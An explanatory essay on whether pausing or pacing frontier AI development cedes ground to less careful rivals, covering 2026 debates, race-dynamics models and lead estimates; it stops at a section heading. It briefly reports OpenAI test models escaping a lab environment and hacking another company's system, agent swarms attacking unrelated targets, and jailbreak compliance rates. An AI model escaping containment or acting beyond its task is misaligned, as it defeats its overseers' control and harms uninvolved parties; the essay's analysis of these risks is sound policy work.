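# Slowing or pausing AI development and the risk of ceding the lead to less careful rivals

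## What the argument against slowing down says, and who makes it

Slowing AI development means that developers of the most capable AI systems, or the governments that regulate them, deliberately limit how fast those systems improve. They may choose a pause or moratorium, which stops a stated kind of development for a time, or pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Supporters of either want time to make the systems safe, and time for the public to settle political questions that would otherwise be settled by default. The standard objection is that a country or company that slows while its competitors carry on may lose the lead to a less careful rival, and the world may then be worse off than if nobody had slowed. By September 2026 the US president, the Speaker of the House and the heads of several AI companies were publicly arguing over this objection.

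### What the companies build, and why some people want more time

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier company builds such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones. In China, large groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with start-ups such as DeepSeek. A company trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through computer chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. Most companies then sell access to the model. Chinese companies more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and writes about AI risk, notes that it is hard to make money that way.

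AI development depends on compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run models. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in capability to using more compute. Compute also helps indirectly, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. American companies design the best chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that make the most advanced ones. The United States and its allies can therefore limit China's access to compute through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by distillation, which means putting millions of questions to a stronger model and training their own model on its answers.

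Recursive self-improvement means AI models doing the research that produces better AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats it as a spectrum in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no person intervening or understanding how. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future.

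If research speeds up in this way, everything that depends on human institutions falls further behind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

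### The argument, premise by premise

People who make the objection rarely spell it out. Written in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The leader is more careful than the follower.
2. The follower will not slow down when the leader does.
3. The lead, meaning the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader can do today, is short.
4. Being first brings lasting power.
5. Therefore slowing down is worse than going on.

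Anthropic offers figures for the first premise. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. But Anthropic competes with the laboratories it is describing, and the figures mostly concern people misusing a model, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer can keep control of one. The leader has also had a serious failure of control. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's test models escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal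 system, according to Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

"Careful" can also refer to what the winner would do with its power. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove that limit, so a Chinese lead would make repression easier and more thorough both in China and in the countries that buy its systems. Someone could accept this and still doubt that American laboratories are better at controlling their models. Both senses of "careful" affect how much extra time is worth and how much harm losing the lead would do, and the first premise depends on those answers.

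The second premise contains two claims. The first is that the follower would not slow down on its own. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls this a common intuition but disputes it, arguing that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that a slower America would slow them too. Whether the follower would keep going depends partly on facts about AI, and partly on whether companies and states have kept going in the past when a rival held back. The second claim is that nobody could get the follower to accept shared limits and keep to them. That depends on whether the leader has something worth trading and whether each side can check what the other is doing.

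The third premise usually rests on an estimate that the US leads China by about half a year. Whether that lead is short depends on how much delay each way of slowing down causes, and some cause very little. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, rejects measuring the lead in months, arguing that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, and that a few months of research matter much less.

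The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a follower who overtakes for a year and then falls back has done limited harm. Anthropic gives two mechanisms. Better models speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI spreads to other technologies. And as models do more of the research on their own successors, an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in methods, and then a durable lead. In the extreme case the result is lock-in, an early choice or seizure of power that later generations cannot undo. Anthropic does not go that far, and warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

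Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the premise more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics still count for so much. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. The second question is harder for defenders of the premise, because the more powerful they assume AI will be in order to show that first place matters, the more reason there is to worry about control.

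Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and its choices do not affect the follower. If the leader gives up three months, it is still four months ahead, but if it gives up twelve, it is five months behind. So the premises rule out long slowdowns but not short ones, unless every month of lead is worth more than the safety work a month of delay would allow. Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about whether that is true.

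### Rival states and rival companies

People make the same argument about two kinds of rival. In the version about countries, the United States leads and China is the rival. In the version about companies, a firm that considers itself responsible reasons that if it stops, customers and researchers will go to a less careful firm, and other firms will keep advancing the technology.

Anthropic was founded on the company version of the argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors then copy them, partly to win recruits. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also concedes that the effect is stronger for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The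 company version can therefore justify moving quite fast in the name of caution.

The company and state versions of the argument differ in who could solve the problem. A single law can bind every company in a country, so that none loses ground to the others by complying, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China. The state version also gives a government a reason not to pass such a law. Anthropic itself predicted in its May paper that governments in a neck-and-neck race might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

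The objection is strongest against unilateral restraint, where one actor holds back without a promise that others will do the same. It is weaker against a coordinated slowdown, in which rivals hold back under shared terms, and most people who want a complete stop want a coordinated one. Pause AI, a campaign group that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* presents as the most extreme in its category, responds to concerns about China by calling for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Opponents can still reply that such a treaty is unachievable, but that is a separate objection and needs its own evidence.

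### From the 2023 letter to "pacing"

The first prominent call to pause AI development was for a coordinated pause. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

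No frontier company paused. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a slowdown. That July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, announced his own frontier company, xAI. Much of the debate then shifted to competition. When DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment. The White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

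The idea came back in 2026 from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic argued that governments and developers should be able to decide together to slow or temporarily halt dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July hacking incident, employees of nearly a dozen firms published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered more than 1,171 signatures. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed it, as did Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical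 and governance tools that pacing would require.

The letter's signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, attributes the number of signatures to this choice, since people could sign without agreeing on whether the time had come or how bad the danger was. The signatures show that more than a thousand insiders thought the world should be able to slow frontier AI development, but not how many would have slowed it that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the general idea in statements to CNN.

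On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because models were helping to build the next models. His second was the July incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

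He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or of cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. In his view, spending an extra year or two on alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

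This argument works well for laboratory research but less well for politics. Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, but legislatures could have begun that before capable agents existed. By his own comparison to the slow-moving Treebeard, they are the part of the system that most needed an early start.

### Who holds what in 2026

President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development. He said the United States is ahead of China and must keep its advantage because "whoever wins AI wins", which is the argument's fourth premise. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites Reuters for his remarks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a softer line, saying that laboratories should answer for what they create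 but the country has to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters for Johnson's and Bessent's remarks. If Johnson was responding to Amodei, his objection did not apply, because Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting model training. The White House did not reject every form of oversight. Amodei noted in November that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to the first one he had proposed.

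David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, stated the third premise most sharply. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and "so really, every month counts". It also points out that Sacks, while in office, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, although American chips supply much of China's compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends such sales on the grounds that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, someone who believes the lead is only months long would normally want to stop exports that shorten it.

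Amodei accepts most of the objection's premises but draws a different conclusion. His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states as far as they can verify them. The size of the American lead limits the second step. If democracies slow by more than that lead, he writes, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore also wants to extend the lead with tighter export controls and measures against distillation and theft.

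In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that anyone would ever use a lead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Most evaluations put Chinese models behind, but the sense that China is catching up persists, encouraged by facts such as its abundant electricity, which cannot make up for a shortage of chips. If no lead ever feels large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for a different reason. He agrees that an unregulated race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not think the industry should police itself.

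The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei allows far too little time for safety. Lifland writes on its behalf that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to signal seriousness to China, and then make a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks development should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem set on racing whatever happens, and then as slowly as possible without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, but the group and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs and whether a pause would bring China to the table or merely waste months. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable",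 though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

In China, commentators have questioned whether the American camps disagree. Experts quoted in Qi's article in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, say that the officials who reject a moratorium and the executives who want to slow down share the aim of containing China and preserving American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He expects no company to slow down itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The newspaper has an obvious interest in this reading, but Amodei's essay lends it some support, since he asks for both restraint and a wider lead over China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the hostile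 reaction of China's commerce ministry two days after the essay came out, along with Amodei's request that Washington sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment to make them. A government that sees an offer to slow down together as a containment scheme has little reason to accept it, and its refusal would seem to confirm the second premise.

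## What extra time is worth, and what losing first place costs

Slowing down makes sense only if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of losing ground to a rival. To compare the two, a company or government has to estimate how quickly extra time reduces the danger and how much worse the world would be with the rival in front.

### What the time is for

Most proposals for using extra time put alignment research first. In his November essay, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Training and inspection are research problems, so more time should help. Willingness to hold a model back depends on incentives and law, so extra time helps with that only if somebody uses it to change the rules.

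Improving security is a less obvious use of extra time. A trained model is a file of parameters, so anyone who copies the file has the model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that theft would let a rival close the gap at very little cost. Cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely are expensive and may put off good researchers. Strict security can also fail, as it did when secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, leaked to the Soviet Union. Security work still has to come early, because a rival that can steal the leader's models can erase the lead and the extra time it provides.

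*We Must Pace the Frontier* asks for time for public deliberation, but deliberation also needs information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy, which hampers public debate, and that it makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If that is right, a slower race would give the public more information as well as more time to deliberate.

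MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the longest list of uses for extra time in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Besides AI systems seizing control, they worry about new weapons, the concentration of power, value lock-in, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space. No slowdown anyone has proposed would be long enough to settle all of these problems. But they ask which ones people could leave to a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task), provided that it was aligned. Some can't wait, because they arise before a superintelligence exists, the window for dealing with them closes early, the first decisions set precedents, or the remedy takes years to work. The extra time that matters is the time needed for alignment and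 for these urgent problems. Someone who counts the concentration of power among them will want new institutions in place before the most capable systems arrive, and so will want a longer slowdown than someone who cares only about alignment.

### How much time safety needs

In September, Amodei said he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he added that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even allowing for AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. He calls those plans nebulous. The AI Futures Project therefore demands many years rather than one or two.

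The two positions are partly about different targets. A year could halve a risk and still leave it far from very small. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if Anthropic were three months ahead of everyone else, the chance of AI systems taking over against people's wishes would still be around 20%. With a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, he thinks the risk would be substantially lower, though he gives no number. His overall estimate of the risk is about 40%. These are one person's judgements, not based on experiments, but they make the claim that more time helps more concrete.

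The different targets reflect a disagreement about the value of studying today's models. Amodei thinks researchers can learn what they need from them. Greenblatt doubts that the lessons will last, because once AI models automate AI research, they may quickly produce very different systems, and evidence about current models would then be only weakly relevant to the ones that matter. He therefore thinks a month of safety work just before or during that transition is worth more than a month now.

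How risk falls over time matters as much as how long a slowdown lasts. Suppose the risk today is 20% and each year of work halves what remains. The first year removes ten percentage points and the second removes five, so even a short slowdown is well worth having. Now suppose that nothing works until the fifth year, when researchers come to understand the problem and the risk drops to 2%. A one-year slowdown then doesn't reduce the risk, and only a long one is worth having. Amodei's proposal makes most sense if risk falls roughly as in the first case, and the AI Futures Project's if it falls in a way closer to the second. Nobody has the data to say which is right.

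### Lock-in through haste, through defeat and through a pause

People on all sides appeal to lock-in, and they fear different versions of it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence could overpower rival states, it would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. An American project built in a race would be quick and secret, with no public input, so the United States might win the race but lose its democracy. Amodei partly shares this worry. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, know most about using the models and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

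Opponents of slowing usually worry about defeat by a rival. Anthropic says that democracies must lead because the countries in front can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. In the essay Axios excerpted, Amodei calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States and notes that its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. If AI replaced human enforcers, such a government might never fall.

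But the decision depends on the difference between an American victory and a Chinese one. Someone who expects an American victory to preserve elections, courts and a free press will see a huge difference. Katzke and Futerman see a much smaller one, since they doubt that anyone can make a superintelligence answerable to democratic institutions, and they think the best result might be an enlightened despotism. Both sides could agree about how bad a Chinese victory would be and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

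A pause could also entrench the power of whoever enforces it, because they must be able to inspect data centres, refuse permission to train, and decide when the pause ends. It would also preserve the lead of the companies and states that had the best models when it began, since they would keep those models. People who have drafted an international ban on developing superintelligence admit that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They also accept that it would give up some of AI's benefits along with the American lead. The danger of entrenchment is easier to limit in a pause than in a race, because negotiators can write an expiry date and a right of withdrawal into a treaty, but officials are usually slow to give up emergency powers.

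### A rule for the decision

One rule puts these considerations together. Score a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI, as a loss of 1, and a good outcome under the leader as a loss of 0. Then slow down if

*safety gain > added chance that the rival is first × penalty for a rival's win.*

The safety gain is how much slowing down reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe. The penalty is how much worse the outcome is if the rival gets there first, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1. Suppose slowing down cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, raises the rival's chance of being first by 10 points, and the penalty is 0.4. The gain is 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. The gain is slightly larger, so the leader should slow down.

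| Safety gain | Added chance that the rival is first | Penalty for a rival's win | Cost of slowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | slow |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | go on |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 | go on |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | go on |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | slow |

Each change in the table is well within the range over which informed people disagree, so anyone who calls the answer obvious is either using more extreme numbers or leaving one out.

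The penalty includes the rival's own accident risk, which people often forget. Suppose the leader still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after slowing, the rival has a 25% chance, and a rival-led world without an accident is a third as bad as a catastrophe. The expected loss if the rival comes first is then 0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.50, and subtracting the leader's 0.10 gives the penalty of 0.4 used above. If the rival's risk is 45%, the penalty rises to about 0.53 and the expected harm from slowing to 0.053, which makes going on the better choice. If the rival is as careful as the leader, the penalty falls to 0.3 and slowing is clearly better. A leader can therefore reduce the expected harm from its own slowdown by sharing safety methods with its rival. Including the rival's accidents in both the penalty and the overall chance of catastrophe would count them twice.

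The rule also explains why the AI Futures Project wants an international deal. If a leader only months ahead slowed for two years, its rival would very probably come first. Assuming the rival's chance of coming first rises by 70 percentage points and the penalty is 0.4, the slowdown would have to cut the risk by more than 28 points to be worth it. Greenblatt put the risk for a developer with a three-month lead at 20%, so even removing that risk entirely would not be enough. If the rival also slowed and its chance of coming first stayed the same, any real fall in the risk would justify the slowdown.

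The rule leaves out the harm done by waiting. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, each year of delay means more deaths, whoever wins the race. The rule also leaves out how one side's choices affect the other. It treats the rival's carefulness as fixed, but a rival may well cut corners because it is in a race.

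### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this happens. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a ceiling *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

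They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and only the owner changes. The gain is *εse*/*μ*.
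- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss from cutting further are equal, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* is at least as large as *en*. Adding teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making a win riskier. Enmity raises it because it makes beating the others worth more. A higher ceiling on capability lowers it because skill then decides the race, and cutting safety does little to help a team win.

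Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Call it *Δ*. The leader can then choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e* (up to 1) and no higher, because beyond that point the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. Putting a ceiling of *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives these results:

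| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | their own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | everyone's capability | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | nothing | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | nothing | 20% |

Armstrong and colleagues note exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

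The formula *Δ*/*e* is relevant to slowing down because it gives the level of safety a leader can maintain, which rises with a longer lead (*Δ*) or lower enmity (*e*). Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. But trying to lengthen the lead can increase enmity. If export controls stretch a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but double the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay makes this a real concern, although nobody can measure enmity on such a scale.

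The model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the first AI decides everything, that every team dislikes every other equally, and that each team makes a single choice, with no chance to wait, watch or make a deal. Someone who rejects the premise that being first brings lasting power should expect much weaker pressure to cut corners.

### What a follower does when it falls behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a decisive advantage from a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster hurts both states equally and is worse for each than losing the race. Both learn at the same average speed, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

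The danger depends on how hostile the follower is and how good its technology is. A moderately hostile follower, or one with little chance of winning with what it has, holds off unless it catches up, so the risk is lower while the gap stays open. A very hostile follower will gamble on a cruder version that might just win. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and no longer needs to gamble, so the shared risk falls. Losing a lead is therefore not always bad for safety. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should manage the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better. Their model holds the speed of learning fixed, so it cannot show what happens when a leader slows its research.

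Some experimental evidence about followers points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose it, and participants in general also responded to their opponent's last move. Governments have advisers, rules and far more to lose than players in an experiment, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a reckless follower will become careful if it falls further behind.

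Stafford and colleagues also find that making a powerful technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, an effect they call risk compensation. States that would have used a weaker, better understood version now dare to use the strong one. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it matters less between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the strong version regardless. A short slowdown that produced a partial solution to alignment might therefore do harm if it persuaded a cautious company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The remedy is to decide before the slowdown how safe the technology must be before development resumes.

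Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the idea that a race is more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. On balance, public information is safer than private information, except in very decisive races, where a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. So whether a leader should publish how far ahead it is depends again on how much being first is worth.

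### When each side would hold back if it could be sure of the other

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view. It argues that racing is risky enough to be a bad choice even for a selfish state, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

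Katzke and Futerman make the most detailed case for a different description of the race. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. A nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate then has good reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The leader can avoid an attack if its rivals have not noticed what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. It can also avoid one by keeping the project secret, but that is hardly possible at such a scale. Finally, rivals may hold off if they believe they can still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. A leap in capability large enough to overwhelm every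 other military would also leave very little time to develop methods of control. For these reasons, and because of the danger to democracy at home, they conclude that both states should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

If so, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would, and would race if it were not. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back when *p* is above one in nine. The exact threshold means little, since they chose the payoffs only to illustrate the ranking. If the lone racer got 9 instead, because the danger was smaller or the prize larger, the state would need to be more than 50%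 sure that its rival would hold back. If the lone racer got 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much the state trusted its rival. Which game it is therefore depends on whether winning alone, with all its dangers, is better than nobody winning.

People who think superintelligence is controllable and dominance is tolerable will see a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone will not get them out of it, so they would need penalties for racing that are large enough to change the payoffs. For people who share Katzke and Futerman's fears, reassurance that rivals will abstain is enough, but it must be solid. In another of their examples, an American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers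 as bad as losing control. The government therefore builds, but it would abstain if the chance of China building one were 5%.

Repeated interaction can help firms avoid a race if the danger is great enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic analysis of racing between AI companies, summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Racing indefinitely can be an equilibrium when that risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace.

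Secrecy made disaster less likely in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but here it makes restraint harder. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot make a deal, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that interact repeatedly can each slow down on the understanding that the other will too, but only if each has some way of seeing what the other is building. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that keeping knowledge secret can interfere with building trust when teams need an agreement.

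## How far ahead the leader is

Both the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and Amodei's plan for pacing depend on how many months ahead the leader is. Nobody can observe that number until the follower reaches the leader's current level, so researchers usually measure how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now. The two figures agree only if both sides improve steadily and at the same speed.

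### Looking back from the best Chinese model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the most widely cited estimate of the American lead over China. It combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then measures the gap on each day as the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score to date, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

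This kind of gap grows by a day for every day without a new Chinese record and drops by months when one arrives. When Epoch's data ended, no Chinese model had beaten o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the gap stood at about eight months and was still growing. A strong Chinese release in January could have cut it sharply without any change in how fast either side was working, so the average over several years is more informative than the gap on any one day.

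The scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3 points, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2. According to a newsletter analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), OpenAI's best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the range for Qwen3-Max covers about 11 months of progress. Most ranges are narrower, and the one for Kimi K2 Thinking, another leading Chinese model of 2025, covers three and a half months. The tests are not precise enough to estimate the lag to the nearest month.

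Gaps in points or percentages are even harder to interpret. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. On Epoch's scale, the best Chinese model of late 2025 scored less than 6% below the best American one but was about eight months behind.

### What release dates leave out

Epoch dates a model from its public release, but companies use their models internally before that. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch on 7 April. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are the writer's own estimate, which outsiders can't check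 without knowing when each company finished each model.

Measuring the lag by looking back also ignores how far the leader has moved beyond the follower's level. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it scored 155.5 on Epoch's index and Mythos Preview scored 161. Kimi K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models from earlier that year, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored 200.

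To estimate the lead, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores until it reached 161. The trend gets there in March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the fastest-improving Chinese companies, get there in under nine months. These figures count from the April launch, so between five and eight months remained when Kimi K3 was announced. Anthropic may also have had something better than Mythos Preview by then. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the time remaining, which is a forecast.

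### Why one model can be one month behind or five

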